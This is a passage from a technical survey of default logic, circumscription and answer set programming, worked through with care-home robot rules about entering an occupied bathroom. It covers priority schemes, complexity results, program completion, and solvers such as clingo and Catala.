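loaded after an action  ↔  the action is loading
                           ∨ (loaded before it ∧ the action is not unloading)
```

Waiting neither loads nor unloads the gun, so the gun stays loaded. The robot with 20 actions and 50 properties now needs about 50 axioms instead of almost 1,000. But because the axiom uses a double arrow, its author has to edit it whenever she learns of another cause, as with the classical bathroom formula.

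Answer set programming solves the problem with defaults after all. Lifschitz, in *The Dramatic True Story of the Frame Default*, points out that the Yale example never tested the default that Reiter had proposed for the frame problem in 1980. Under that default, a property that holds before an action also holds afterwards if this is consistent. Hanks and McDermott had instead kept McCarthy's abnormality axioms and added a default that minimised them. Written as rules with Reiter's idea, the story looks like this:

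```
time(0..2).  alive(0).
load(0).  wait(1).  shoot(2).

loaded(T+1) :- load(T).
-alive(T+1) :- shoot(T), loaded(T).

loaded(T+1) :- loaded(T), time(T), not -loaded(T+1).
alive(T+1)  :- alive(T),  time(T), not -alive(T+1).
```

No rule has `-loaded` as its head, so in the only answer set the gun is still loaded at time 2 and the person is dead at time 3. The unwanted model depended on reading axiom 3 backwards, inferring from the person's survival that the gun was unloaded, and rules don't allow that inference. Dupin de Saint-Cyr and colleagues make the same point about action languages, noting that if the effect of shooting were equivalent to its contrapositive, firing at a living person would magically unload the gun. The invented carer in the short default logic version of the bathroom rule came from the same kind of backward step.

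The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the technical frame problem as more or less solved, given these and other solutions. Anyone writing rules about actions still has to choose one of the solutions, because the obvious first attempt in circumscription or default logic failed. A good test is to insert an uneventful wait between each cause and its effect and check that the program still gives one answer.

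She also has to decide how long each fact should last. Hanks and McDermott remark that if several years passed before the shot, it would be reasonable to assume that the gun was no longer loaded. Permissions raise the same question:

```
approved(T+1) :- approved(T), time(T), not -approved(T+1).
```

Under this rule, an approval for one visit to the bathroom remains valid until some other rule derives `-approved`. If the author forgets that rule, the approval lasts as long as the program runs. Persistence is more helpful for reports about the occupant. A report of a fall stays on record until a new report that she is up replaces it, without causing a contradiction.

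### Rule sets with no answer

Some rule sets have no extension at all. A single default is enough:

```
: p / ¬p
```

The default `: p / ¬p` has no prerequisite, so it applies whenever `p` is consistent with the beliefs. If we guess a set of beliefs without `¬p`, the default applies and adds `¬p`, which is not in the guess. If we guess a set with `¬p`, the guess blocks the default, and nothing else yields `¬p`. Neither guess matches its result. In answer set programming, the rule `p :- not p.` fails in the same way. The rule behind constraints has the same form, with `falsity` in place of `p` and extra conditions in the body.

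The default that assumed no carer was present and concluded that one was had this form. A more common cause is a pair of rules that leave no room for each other:

```
forbidden  :- occupied.
-forbidden :- fallen.
```

In case 2 both rules apply and contradict each other, so there is no answer set. Wright runs into this problem when she first tries to give the punishment rules explicit exceptions. If a program covers forty bathrooms, a contradiction about one of them also removes its verdicts on the other thirty-nine.

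A monitor can easily mishandle this result. If there are no answer sets, any statement about "every answer set" is true because no counterexample exists. A monitor that allows an action if every answer set permits it therefore allows everything. So does a monitor that blocks an action only if some answer set forbids it. Both policies blocked entry in case 2, where the rules conflicted but still had answers, yet both fail open when there are none. The two policies that allowed entry in case 2 fail closed, but they also block calls for help.

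Software can easily mistake a lack of answer sets for permission. To check whether `-forbidden` holds in every answer set, it usually adds the constraint `:- -forbidden.`, which removes the answer sets that contain `-forbidden`, and runs the solver to see whether any remain. The result "unsatisfiable" is taken as proof of permission, but rules that had no answer sets before the constraint was added give the same result. The monitor should therefore first run the rules without the constraint, and treat the absence of an answer set as a fault that triggers a fixed response, such as calling the carer and logging the facts.

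Default logic also needs a check that the facts are consistent. If they contradict each other, Reiter's definition gives a single extension that contains every sentence, including both `forbidden` and `¬forbidden`.

Łukaszewicz's version of default logic avoids the problem, since it guarantees an extension for consistent facts. Delgrande and Schaub, in *Expressing Default Logic Variants in Default Logic*, translate his version and three others into Reiter's, so a program for Reiter's logic could run any of them. But in Łukaszewicz's version the default `: p / ¬p` never applies. If a rule writer makes this mistake in a ban, the ban has no effect and no error message appears. For safety rules it is better to get no extension, because that reveals the mistake.

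### Letting the more specific rule win

People often settle conflicts between rules by following the one made for the narrower case, which is also a legal maxim. Poole (1985) turned this idea into a formal test in *On the Comparison of Theories*. For example, birds normally fly, emus normally do not, every emu is a bird, and Edna is an emu. To compare the two defaults, we imagine knowing different facts about Edna. If we knew only that she was a bird, only the first default would apply. If we knew that she was an emu, both would apply. The emu default is therefore more specific, so we conclude that Edna does not fly.

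The test requires the author to separate facts that hold in every case, such as "emus are birds", from facts about the case in hand, such as "Edna is an emu". In the bathroom, the general fact is that nobody can fall in there without being in there:

```
fallen → occupied
```

This line makes the nurse's default more specific than the family's, so the nurse's prevails in case 2. Without it, neither is more specific, because `fallen` alone would trigger only the nurse's default and `occupied` alone only the family's. With it, the counter-exception can be a third default, `fallen ∧ carer : forbidden / forbidden`, which is more specific than both and restores the ban in case 3.

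Poole stresses that people can add general and specific rules in any order, without editing the other rules or even knowing they exist. The family and the nurse can therefore both leave their rules as they are. But with McCarthy's abnormality predicates, whoever writes the general rule has to provide for exceptions in advance.

The method cannot resolve the burst pipe case if the default's prerequisite is only `burst`. A pipe can burst in an empty bathroom, so the default is not more specific than the ban, and the two remain in conflict. The rule writer has to use `occupied ∧ burst` instead. Even then, if a pipe bursts while a carer is attending to a fallen occupant, the rule for `occupied ∧ burst` permits entry, the rule for `fallen ∧ carer` forbids it, and neither is more specific. Poole leaves such cases ambiguous, as he does the case of a Republican Quaker. He also gives an example in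 which specificity settles each of two conflicts but not a further question that depends on both.

A narrow rule can be less important than the general rule it overrides. For example, if more specific rules take priority, a relative's note saying the robot may use the old fan heater in the bathroom overrides a general ban on electrical appliances near water.

### Three priority schemes, three answers

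An author can rank the defaults herself instead of relying on scope. In the 1990s Brewka, and independently Baader and Hollunder, extended default logic so that the highest-ranked applicable default goes first. If the nurse's default ranks above the family's, it applies first in case 2 and blocks the ban, leaving only one extension. In case 1 there is no fall, so the ban applies as usual. Delgrande and Schaub later translated ranked defaults into ordinary ones, using extra atoms to control the order in which they apply. Prioritised circumscription ranks abnormality markers in a similar way.

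A ranking is enough for two rules, but for three its meaning can depend on the scheme. Liao, Oren and colleagues (2017), in *Prioritized Norms in Formal Argumentation*, compare three schemes on a puzzle about a corporal with three superior officers. It is winter, and he has these orders:

| Rank | Officer | Order |
|---|---|---|
| lowest | captain | in winter, turn the heating on |
| middle | major | in winter, keep the window closed |
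| highest | colonel | if the heating is on, open the window |

The scheme that Liao and colleagues call Greedy always applies the highest-ranked order whose condition already holds. The heating is off at first, so the colonel's order does not apply. The major's order outranks the captain's, so Greedy applies it first and the window stays closed. The captain's order then turns the heating on. The colonel's order now applies, but Greedy has already applied the major's order to keep the window closed. The corporal ends up with the heating on and the window closed, in breach of the colonel's order, which ranks highest.

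Reduction, which comes from Brewka and Eiter, starts from a guess at the outcome, for example that the heating is on and the window is open. The conditions of all three orders then hold, so one drops the conditions and applies the instructions by rank. The colonel's "open the window" comes first and blocks the major's "keep it closed", and then the captain's "heating on" applies. The result matches the guess. If the guess is instead that the heating is on and the window is closed, the same three instructions still produce an open window, so that guess fails.

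Optimization, based on work by Hansen, first selects the orders that the corporal can obey together, starting with the highest-ranked. He can obey both the colonel and the major by keeping the window closed and the heating off. He could not also obey the captain, so the captain's order is discarded. The only remaining instruction is to keep the window closed.

Liao and colleagues also explain the first two results by comparing chains of reasoning. The chain for opening the window uses the captain's order and then the colonel's. Under Greedy, a chain is only as strong as its weakest link, here the captain's order, so this one loses to the major's order. It wins under Reduction, where its strength is that of its last link, the colonel's order.

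The same pattern could easily arise in a house with a smoke alarm. The family's rule, which ranks lowest, sends the robot into the bathroom when the alarm sounds. The insurer's rule, which ranks second, keeps the bathroom door shut during an alarm. The manufacturer's rule, which ranks highest, requires an open door whenever the robot is inside a room. Under Greedy, the robot goes in and shuts the door. Under Reduction, it goes in and leaves the door open. Under Optimization, the door stays shut and the instruction to go in no longer applies. The same ranking therefore leads to three different behaviors. A rule author should test any software with priorities on these three rules before relying on it, to see which answer it gives.

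If the highest-ranked rules matter most, Greedy is a poor choice, because it led the robot to break the top rule, which the robot could have kept. With Optimization, the robot kept the top two rules but did not go in.

### Comparing finished answer sets

The tool asprin, an extension of the clingo solver, compares whole answer sets instead of the rules that produced them. Suppose the family's and the nurse's defaults are in the program as a pair of rules with two answer sets in case 2. The author can then add:

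```
#preference(fewer_bans, subset) { forbidden }.
#optimize(fewer_bans).
```

In case 2, asprin returns the answer set without the ban. Case 1 has only one answer set, so the preference has no effect and the ban stands. In circumscription, minimising `forbidden` too early removed the ban by introducing an unsupported abnormality. This cannot happen with asprin, because every answer set has already passed the usual test.

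Weak constraints add up penalties, so several minor violations can outweigh a major one at the same level. With the type `subset`, asprin ranks one answer set above another only if it contains fewer of the listed atoms and none that the other lacks. Otherwise it leaves them unranked. Rule writers can also combine preferences or define their own types. The preference above is risky because it favours entry in every conflict about the bathroom, including those the rule writer has not thought of.

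### Prohibitions first, or stop

The simplest way to settle conflicts is a fixed rule that prohibitions win, as in Cedar. In an answer set program, it is enough to remove the escape clause from the ban:

```
forbidden  :- occupied.
-forbidden :- fallen, not forbidden.
```

Case 2 now has one answer set, in which the robot may not enter. The method needs no ranking, and nobody can weaken a ban by adding a permission elsewhere. But the nurse's rule then has no effect in an occupied bathroom, and the method cannot resolve a conflict between two prohibitions, like the earlier one between the bans on entering and waiting.

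A program can also stop with an error when rules conflict, as Catala does. For a robot, it is more useful to find conflicts before anyone installs the rules. A test program can run the family's and the nurse's defaults on all 27 possible records of `occupied`, `fallen` and `carer`, and report every record that does not have exactly one answer set. It finds three, all with `occupied` and `fallen` known to be true. A carer is present in one, absent in another and unreported in the third. The family and the nurse can then decide what the robot should do in each case. They will probably want it to stay out if a carer is present and go in if a carer is absent or unreported, which is the rule the bathroom example began with.

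## Expressive power, length and computing cost

A test program can try all 27 records for the bathroom rule, which depends on only three reported facts. With forty such facts there would be 3⁴⁰ records, about twelve billion billion. Larger rule sets need a method that avoids trying every record, and how well such a method can work depends partly on the language the rules are written in.

### Five classes of problem

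Complexity theorists classify problems by how fast the computing time grows with the size of the input in the worst case. Five classes are enough to compare languages without variables:

- P contains the problems that a program can solve in polynomial time, which means that the time stays below a fixed power of the input's length, such as n³.
- NP contains the problems where a "yes" has a short proof that a program can check in polynomial time. To prove that some short plan obeys all the house rules, it is enough to present one.
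- coNP contains the problems where a "no" has such a proof. To prove that a ban does not follow from some classical sentences, it is enough to present one situation in which the sentences are true and the ban is false.
- Σ₂ᵖ contains the problems where a "yes" has a short proof, but checking the proof may mean solving a coNP problem.
- Π₂ᵖ is the same as Σ₂ᵖ, with "no" in place of "yes".

A problem is complete for a class if it is as hard as any other problem in the class. Theorists generally assume that the five classes are all different. If so, no program can solve a complete problem from the last four in polynomial time on every input.

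*Space Efficiency of Propositional Knowledge Representation Formalisms* (Cadoli, Donini and colleagues, 2000) collects results by Cook (1971) on classical logic, Marek and Truszczyński (1991) on normal programs, Gottlob (1992) on default logic, and Eiter and Gottlob (1993) on circumscription. Gottlob's paper also covers autoepistemic logic. Eiter and Gottlob later settled the case of disjunctive programs, which, unlike normal programs, allow "or" in the head of a rule. "Answer" in the table means a model, minimal model, extension, expansion or answer set.

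| Language | Does a conclusion hold in every answer? | Does it hold in at least one? | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classical logic | coNP-complete | NP-complete | Cook |
| Answer set programs, stratified | in P | in P | standard result |
| Answer set programs, normal | coNP-complete | NP-complete | Marek and Truszczyński |
| Answer set programs, disjunctive | Π₂ᵖ-complete | Σ₂ᵖ-complete | Eiter and Gottlob |
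| Circumscription | Π₂ᵖ-complete | Σ₂ᵖ-complete | Eiter and Gottlob |
| Default logic | Π₂ᵖ-complete | Σ₂ᵖ-complete | Gottlob |
| Autoepistemic logic | Π₂ᵖ-complete | Σ₂ᵖ-complete | Gottlob |

In a stratified program, no conclusion depends on its own absence, so a machine can easily evaluate the program one layer at a time, starting from the lowest. Apt, Blair and Walker proved that the result is the same however one divides the program into layers.

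The problems in the last four rows are harder than the one for normal programs because a proposed answer is harder to check. For a normal program, a machine computes the reduct and compares the result with the proposed answer, which takes polynomial time. In default logic, a justification can be any formula, so testing whether it contradicts the current beliefs is a problem in classical logic. In circumscription, the machine has to rule out every model with fewer abnormalities.

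These are worst cases. The bathroom defaults contain only atoms, negated atoms and one "and" between two of them. If the facts are equally simple, a program can test consistency by checking whether any atom appears together with its negation. Default logic is then no harder than normal answer set programming.

After an accident, an inspector may have a complete description of what happened and ask only whether the rules allow for it. Cadoli and colleagues also list the computational complexity of this question. It is in P for classical logic and normal programs, coNP-complete for circumscription, and Σ₂ᵖ-complete for default logic, where the machine has to find an extension that fits the description.

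### What variables add

Most household rules apply to every room or every person, so they contain variables. If the rules stay the same while the house gains rooms and residents, the number of copies that grounding produces grows only polynomially, and the classes in the table still apply. If the rules can also grow and gain variables, the worst case is exponentially harder. Function symbols make the worst case harder still because they can produce infinitely many terms.

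Bonatti and colleagues worked out how much computation circumscription requires in description logics, which are restricted forms of first-order logic. These logics describe things by properties, such as being occupied, and by relations between two things, such as a person being in a room. If circumscription minimises or fixes only properties, a program can always find the answer, though the worst case takes at least exponential time. A constant limit on the number of minimised and fixed properties makes the problem somewhat easier.

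Fixing even one relation makes the problem undecidable. The advice to keep `occupied` fixed is therefore safe if `occupied` is a property of a room, but not if the author replaces it with a relation between people and rooms. She can avoid undecidability by listing all the rooms and people, which reduces the rules to the propositional case.

First-order default logic is undecidable because, as Reiter explained, no general procedure can establish that something does not follow. Researchers who combine defaults with description logics therefore usually apply the defaults only to individuals named in the records. A default ban on visitors in the medicine room would then cover Mrs Jones, whose name is in the visitors' book, but not a visitor whom the robot's records describe only as "somebody who came with her".

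### How long the rules have to be

Two languages can be equally hard to reason in and still need very different amounts of space for the same knowledge. Cadoli and colleagues measure this by the length of the shortest formula that expresses it. In their example, a customer wants a sandwich or a salad but not both, and water or a coke but not both. Classical logic needs four clauses:

```
(sandwich ∨ salad) ∧ (¬sandwich ∨ ¬salad) ∧ (water ∨ coke) ∧ (¬water ∨ ¬coke)
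```

Circumscription needs only `(sandwich ∨ salad) ∧ (water ∨ coke)`, with all four atoms minimised, because no minimal model contains both dishes or both drinks.

The important question is whether a translation into classical logic can stay within some polynomial of the original length, since merely halving the length hardly matters. Cadoli and colleagues allow the translation to take any amount of time, because people usually write the rules long before anyone asks a question about them. The translation may also add or re-encode atoms, as long as a polynomial-size circuit can convert each situation or question to match. They distinguish translations that preserve the situations the rules allow from those that preserve only the conclusions.

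| Translated into classical logic | Length if situations are preserved | Length if conclusions are preserved |
|---|---|---|
| Normal answer set programs | polynomial | polynomial |
| Circumscription | beyond any polynomial | beyond any polynomial |
| Default logic, sceptical | beyond any polynomial | beyond any polynomial |
| Default logic, credulous | does not apply | beyond any polynomial |

The entries "beyond any polynomial" describe the worst case and rest on the assumption that the polynomial hierarchy does not collapse. This hierarchy is an endless series of classes that starts with the five above. It collapses if all classes from some level upwards are the same. Cadoli and colleagues report that most specialists consider a collapse very unlikely.

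Reasoning in a language can also be slow even if the language is not compact. The generalised closed-world assumption, a more cautious version of Reiter's, takes an atom to be false if it is false in every minimal model. Reasoning with it is as hard as reasoning with circumscription, but the result is only a list of false atoms, with at most one entry for each atom in the rules. A machine can compute this list in advance and add it to the classical sentences. Circumscription has no such short list in general, so some of the hard computation has to wait until someone asks a question.

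*The Comparative Linguistics of Knowledge Representation* (Gogic, Kautz and colleagues, 1995) had already compared propositional logic, default logic and circumscription under the stricter condition that a translation must have exactly the same models as the original. Cadoli and colleagues report that Gogic and colleagues found sceptical default logic can store sets of situations more compactly than circumscription. Cadoli and colleagues proved that the two are equally compact, up to a polynomial, for storing conclusions. Gogic and colleagues also showed that adding new atoms makes some languages effectively more expressive. New atoms also kept the classical list of ten exceptions short, since naming each exception avoided 1,024 flat rules.

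According to Cadoli and colleagues, Janhunen found in 1998 that circumscription and autoepistemic logic can both be translated piece by piece into default logic, but default logic cannot be translated back in the same way. By that measure, default logic is the most expressive of the three.

### The completion of the bathroom program

Ordinary exception lists rarely need this extra power. For a large class of answer set programs, a simple procedure produces a classical formula about as long as the program. Take each atom, join the bodies of all its rules with "or", and put a double arrow between the atom and the result. An atom without any rule becomes false. Applied to the two-line bathroom program in case 1, this gives:

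```
forbidden ↔ occupied ∧ ¬exception
exception ↔ fallen ∧ ¬carer
occupied  ↔ true
fallen    ↔ false
carer     ↔ false
```

Replacing `exception` in the first line with its definition gives the formula that an author had to write by hand in classical logic:

```
forbidden ↔ occupied ∧ ¬(fallen ∧ ¬carer)
```

The last two lines supply `¬carer` and `¬fallen`, the extra fact the classical version needed in this case. In case 2, `fallen` becomes true and the completion still supplies `¬carer`, so `¬forbidden` follows.

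A program is tight if no atom depends on itself through a chain of positive conditions, which are conditions without `not`. François Fages proved in 1994 that the answer sets of a tight program are exactly the models of its completion. Lifschitz and Yang (2013), in *Lloyd-Topor Completion and General Stable Models*, count this among the most important results about stable models. One can test for tightness by drawing an arrow from the head of each rule to each of its positive conditions and looking for a cycle. The bathroom program is tight because its only two arrows, from `forbidden` to `occupied` and from `exception` to `fallen`, don't form a cycle.

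The harder direction is to prove that every model of the completion is an answer set. In such a model, each true atom has a rule whose body is true, so that rule's positive conditions are also true and have such rules themselves. If the program has no cycles and finitely many atoms, tracing these rules back always ends at rules with no positive conditions. Working forward from those rules derives every true atom from the reduct, as the test for an answer set requires.

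Cycles through `not` do no harm. The family's and the nurse's conflicting defaults become these two rules:

```
forbidden  :- occupied, not -forbidden.
-forbidden :- fallen, not forbidden.
```

If we treat `-forbidden` as a separate atom that cannot be true together with `forbidden`, the completion in case 2 makes each of them true exactly when the other is false, so it has two models, one for each answer set. Likewise, the completion of `p :- not p` is `p ↔ ¬p`, which has no model, and the rule has no answer set.

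In *Tight Logic Programs*, Erdem and Lifschitz extended Fages's theorem to rules with more complicated bodies. They point out that an ordinary SAT solver, which looks for models of classical formulas, can find the answer sets of a tight program when run on its completion. *On Program Completion, with an Application to the Sum and Product Puzzle* (2023) explains that the theorem also holds for many programs with variables and arithmetic.

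Classical proof tools can be applied to an answer set program through its completion. *Anthem 2.0* (Fandinno, Hansen and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that compares a program with a specification in first-order logic. The user declares the inputs, the outputs and any assumptions about the inputs. The tool then forms the completion and gives it to the theorem prover Vampire. In one example, the program finds prime numbers by removing every product of two smaller numbers, and the specification defines a prime as a number without a proper divisor.

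An inspector could use the classical bathroom formula as the specification in the same way, with `occupied`, `fallen` and `carer` as inputs for each room. A successful proof would cover any number of rooms. The automatic method requires that the program is tight and that its auxiliary predicates do not depend on themselves. A person sometimes has to give the prover hints.

### Permissions that go round in a circle

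Completion can fail when people delegate permission to one another. Suppose a care home counts an entry as approved by a member of staff if she has signed for it, or if she defers to a colleague who has approved it:

```
approved(X) :- signed(X).
approved(X) :- defers(X,Y), approved(Y).
forbidden   :- occupied, not approved(nurse).
```

The nurse defers to the doctor and the doctor defers to the nurse. With those two facts filled in, the completion contains:

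```
approved(nurse)  ↔ signed(nurse)  ∨ approved(doctor)
approved(doctor) ↔ signed(doctor) ∨ approved(nurse)
forbidden        ↔ occupied ∧ ¬approved(nurse)
```

If somebody is in the bathroom and nobody has signed, the program has one answer set, which contains the ban and no approvals. The completion has that model and another, in which two people have each approved because the other has, and the ban does not hold. A classical prover therefore cannot prove the ban from the completion, and a robot that enters unless it can prove a ban would go in without a signature. The program is stratified, so a machine can still find the correct answer set quickly by running the rules as written instead of using the completion.

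Lin and Zhao (2004), in *ASSAT*, repair the completion with loop formulas. A loop is a set of atoms in which each depends on every other through positive conditions within the set. Its formula requires that if any atom in the loop is true, some rule supports the loop from outside. The formula here is:

```
approved(nurse) ∨ approved(doctor) → signed(nurse) ∨ signed(doctor)
```

Without a signature, this removes the false model. Lin and Zhao proved that the models of the completion together with all the loop formulas are exactly the answer sets. *Loop Formulas for Circumscription* (Lee and Lin, 2004) applies the same idea to propositional circumscription.

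The difficulty is the number of loops. If twenty members of staff can all defer to one another, every group of two or more forms a loop, which makes 1,048,555 loops. Lin and Zhao's program therefore adds the formulas only when needed. It runs a SAT solver to find a model of the completion and checks whether the model is an answer set. If not, the program finds a loop whose formula the model violates, adds that formula and runs the solver again. In the example, it needs at most one such formula to reach the ban.

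Lifschitz and Razborov proved in 2006 that a better choice of formulas would not avoid the growth in general, assuming that some problems in P have no polynomial-length formulas, which theorists widely believe. *Canonical Logic Programs are Succinctly Incomparable with Propositional Formulas* (Shen and Zhao, 2014) explains that, under this assumption, some short normal programs about paths have no equivalent classical formulas of polynomial length over the same atoms. The table of translations still has polynomial entries for normal programs because Cadoli and colleagues allow new atoms.

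Shen and Zhao proved that classical logic can also be the shorter of the two languages. A classical formula of polynomial length can require an odd number of switches to be on, but any normal program for this requirement over the same atoms grows exponentially, even if its rules may use `not not`. The pattern they give needs seven rules for four switches and 262,163 for twenty. They recommend answer set programming for rules about paths, such as chains of delegation.

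New atoms make a short repair possible. The false model exists because each approval rests on the other, so it is enough to record which came first. Let `nurse_first` mean that the nurse's approval came before the doctor's, and add two lines to the completion:

```
approved(nurse)  → signed(nurse)  ∨ (approved(doctor) ∧ ¬nurse_first)
approved(doctor) → signed(doctor) ∨ (approved(nurse) ∧ nurse_first)
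```

If both have approved without a signature, the first line requires `nurse_first` to be false and the second requires it to be true, so no such model exists. If the doctor has signed, `nurse_first` can be false and both approvals remain in the model.

Janhunen (2004) generalised this by giving atoms level numbers, so that each atom depends only on atoms with lower numbers. The length of his translation grows more slowly than the square of the program's length. With twenty members of staff, each person's number takes five true-or-false atoms, making one hundred in total, and each of the 380 possible delegations requires comparing two numbers. The result is far shorter than a million loop formulas. Under the assumption about the polynomial hierarchy, adding new atoms cannot keep every translation of circumscription or default logic short, because the results of Cadoli and colleagues hold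 even for translations that add them.

### Easier to edit, or able to say more

When the list of atoms is fixed and the record is complete, classical logic can express every verdict that the exception languages can, because an author can always list the combinations in which entry is forbidden. For a tight program, she can instead use the completion, a classical formula about as long as the program. For rules like the bathroom ban, the advantage of answer set programming is therefore that it makes the rules easier to edit and fills gaps in the record.

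The burst pipe shows the difference in editing. The author adds `exception :- burst.` to the program, and the second line of the completion changes to:

```
exception ↔ (fallen ∧ ¬carer) ∨ burst
```

In classical logic a person has to make that change, but a machine can regenerate the completion from the program. It needs the whole program to do so, because no translation into classical logic can handle each rule separately and then combine the results. Lin and Zhao credit Niemelä with this result for normal programs. The bathroom example shows why it holds. With `occupied` as the only fact, the translation has to imply `forbidden`. Adding sentences for the fact `fallen` could not remove that conclusion, so some of the old sentences have to change, as `fallen ↔ false` does in the completion.

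Delegation shows a difference in the languages' expressive power. The two rules for `approved` work for any list of staff and any pattern of deference. First-order logic cannot define "reachable through any number of steps" with a formula about `signed` and `defers` alone. For a known list of staff, an author can write out the loop formulas or add level numbers, but must then change the translation when somebody joins.

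Circumscription and default logic can also be more concise than classical logic when their rules contain arbitrary formulas. Classical logic can express the same conclusions about a fixed list of atoms, but sometimes only in a text too long to store. The proofs of this difference in length use rule sets that encode difficult logical puzzles, and a list of household exceptions is unlikely to resemble those rule sets.

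## Software and its record in use

In 1992 Benjamin Grosof, a researcher in non-monotonic reasoning, remarked that the field lacked large applications. Since then, answer set programming has gained several working solvers and some industrial users. Default logic is used mainly in Catala, a French programming language for statutes, and in a few experimental robots. People who want to run circumscription or autoepistemic logic usually translate their rules into another language first.

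### Answer set solvers

The usual starting point is clingo, open-source software from the Potassco group at the University of Potsdam. It combines a grounder with a solver, which searches for answer sets. When the search reaches a dead end, the solver records the choices that caused it and avoids that combination afterwards. Researchers in Vienna and Calabria began DLV in the 1990s, and its current version, DLV2, also combines a grounder with a solver. Both systems accept a standard language, so the bathroom program runs on either, but extensions such as asprin's preferences need clingo.

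In both systems the grounder does the work of expanding variables. An author can have clingo print the expanded rules without solving them, which shows whether a rule about times or rooms has produced millions of copies. The grounder also reports atoms that no rule or fact can produce, which catches a dangerous kind of typing error. If somebody writes `exception :- falen, not carer.`, the program is otherwise valid, but the exception never applies and the ban stays in force after every fall. The same message appears for `fallen` whenever the record contains no fall. Declaring the sensor atoms as inputs prevents these false warnings and keeps the real ones visible.

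s(CASP), which runs on the Prolog systems Ciao and SWI-Prolog, avoids grounding by starting from a question. For each rule it constructs dual rules, which state how the conclusion can fail. The bathroom program gets four:

```
not forbidden :- not occupied.
not forbidden :- occupied, exception.
not exception :- not fallen.
not exception :- fallen, carer.
```

In case 2, if we ask whether `not forbidden` holds, the first dual rule fails because `occupied` is a fact. The second requires `exception`, which requires `fallen` and `not carer`. Since `fallen` is a fact and `carer` can't be derived, the answer is yes. The search doesn't use rules about other rooms, and it can leave a time as a variable with limits on its value.

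A contradiction in an answer set program can remove every answer set, even if it arises in rules unrelated to the query. s(CASP) therefore adds to each query a check of the rules that could cause such a contradiction.

### Running the other three logics

DeReS, developed at the University of Kentucky in the mid-1990s, was among the first general solvers for default logic. It searched for extensions directly, and saved time by dividing a theory into layers and solving the lower ones first. Its developers tested it on default theories that encoded graph problems. dl2asp (2010) works out how the formulas in a default theory depend on one another, uses this to translate the theory into an equivalent answer set program, and passes the program to a solver. For defaults as simple as the bathroom pair, an author can do the translation by hand and run the result on clingo.

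Circumscription can also run on an answer set solver. The tool circ2dlp, from Helsinki University of Technology, translates the propositional form, including priorities, into programs with "or" in the head. With asprin an author can write the translation directly. She lets the solver choose every atom freely, turns each classical conditional into a constraint, and asks for the answer sets with the fewest abnormalities:

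```
occupied.
{ ab1; ab2; fallen; carer; forbidden }.

:- occupied, not ab1, not forbidden.
:- fallen, not ab2, not ab1.
:- carer, not ab2.

#preference(fewest, subset) { ab1; ab2 }.
#optimize(fewest).
```

The braces here set no limit on how many atoms may be true, so the answer sets are exactly the classical models before asprin compares them. In case 1, only one model remains after the comparison. It has no abnormality and contains `forbidden`. If the author adds the fact `fallen`, asprin finds models with `ab1` and models with `ab2`. This is the same tie that circumscription produced, and she needs a priority to break it. She should make asprin list all the best answer sets, because a single one does not show whether the ban holds in the others.

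For autoepistemic logic, the Vienna prototype QUIP translated reasoning problems into quantified Boolean formulas, which add "for all" and "there is" over true-or-false values. It is easier to turn `L a ∧ ¬L b → c` into the rule `c :- a, not b`, which gives the results of the stricter definition by Denecker and colleagues rather than Moore's.

### Catala in the French administration

Catala is the most developed software based on default logic. According to its package page, its developers know of no other programming language with default logic built in. By late 2026 the page listed version 1.3.0. It also describes Catala as a research project of Inria, the French national institute for computer science, and warns that the compiler is still unstable and lacks some features.

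Recent releases of Catala have mostly changed the tools around the language. *Version 1.1.0* added a graphical editor for test cases and a display in the programming editor of which tests pass. It also added a warning when two definitions of a variable have identical conditions, which would cause a conflict error as soon as both applied. Another change fixed a bug that could let assertions, which are checks a programmer writes into the code, fail without any message. In *Version 1.2.0*, a programmer can right-click on a variable to see the tree of its definitions and their exceptions, which someone inspecting a plain answer set program has to assemble by hand. The same release slightly relaxes Catala's requirement for complete records by letting an internal variable stay undefined if nothing uses it later.

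The effort of encoding a real law seems manageable. Merigoux (2022) reported that the team wrote 7,000 lines of code to encode the French housing benefits, whose rules fill 106 pages of statutes and regulations. The work took 50 hours of pair programming by a lawyer and a programmer, plus 120 hours of legal research and other programming, for a total of one and a half to two person-months. More than half the hours were spent outside the joint sessions, so a faster compiler or a neater notation would save only part of the time.

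The French tax office, DGFiP, has an income tax project called IR Catala. Labels on the project's task list mark tasks that need a legal interpretation, tasks waiting for the next pair-programming session, work the tax office has validated, and work that has been coded. These labels show that the tax office is taking part in the legal work, but they do not show that the program calculates anybody's tax.

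French income tax is computed in an older language called M, according to code.gouv.fr's *Mlang*. *A Modern Compiler for the French Tax Code* explains that M and its original compiler date from 1990 and that the tax office had come to rely on improvised workarounds to keep up with changes in the law. The remedy was Mlang, a new compiler for the same language, which code.gouv.fr lists among the tax office's repositories.

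No agency is publicly known to calculate real taxes or benefits with Catala. The size of the existing systems is probably one reason. The income tax program has about 100,000 lines of M and C, and the family benefits agency has had some 6.9 million lines of COBOL. To adopt Catala, a tax office has to encode the law again and then show that the old and new programs give every household the same amount, whereas a new compiler for the old language lets it keep its existing program.

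Merigoux and colleagues publish Catala under the Apache licence, so an agency may use and change it freely. However, the maintainer on record is the project's own address, so for support an agency would in practice depend on the research team or have to train its own staff. The project, led by Merigoux, the lawyer Liane Huttner and the CNRS researcher Marie Alauzen, has standing in French research. It won one of the first awards of its kind in February, according to Université Paris-Saclay's *The “Catala” project receives the Scientific Interdisciplinarity Award* (2026).

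### An underwater robot with default rules

*Autonomous Decision-Making With Incomplete Information and Safety Rules Based on Non-Monotonic Reasoning* (Vilchis-Medina, Godary-Déjean and Lesire, 2021) applies default logic to a robot that can be damaged or lost. The robot films fish along straight lines, called transects, that marine biologists have laid out. It has 44 rules, of which 17 are defaults and 27 are exceptions. Most of the rules came from an analysis of the robot's possible faults.

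All the defaults are normal, and the exceptions are classical conditionals. One pair deals with whether the robot knows its position well enough to navigate:

```
: localized / localized
¬usbl_was_captured ∧ ¬gps_was_captured → ¬localized
```

One pair of rules treats the robot as localized, meaning that its position is known, unless it has never received either a GPS signal or a signal from USBL, an acoustic positioning system. A second pair makes filming the next transect the normal goal and withdraws that goal when `¬localized` holds.

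The program runs once a second:

1. It reads the sensors and the state of the robot's equipment, and computes an extension.
2. If the extension contains an emergency order, written `dosafe(a)` for an action a, the robot carries it out at once.
3. Otherwise the program passes the current goal to an ordinary planner, which returns a sequence of actions.
4. The program adds the first action of the plan to the facts and computes a new extension, in case a safety rule requires something else.

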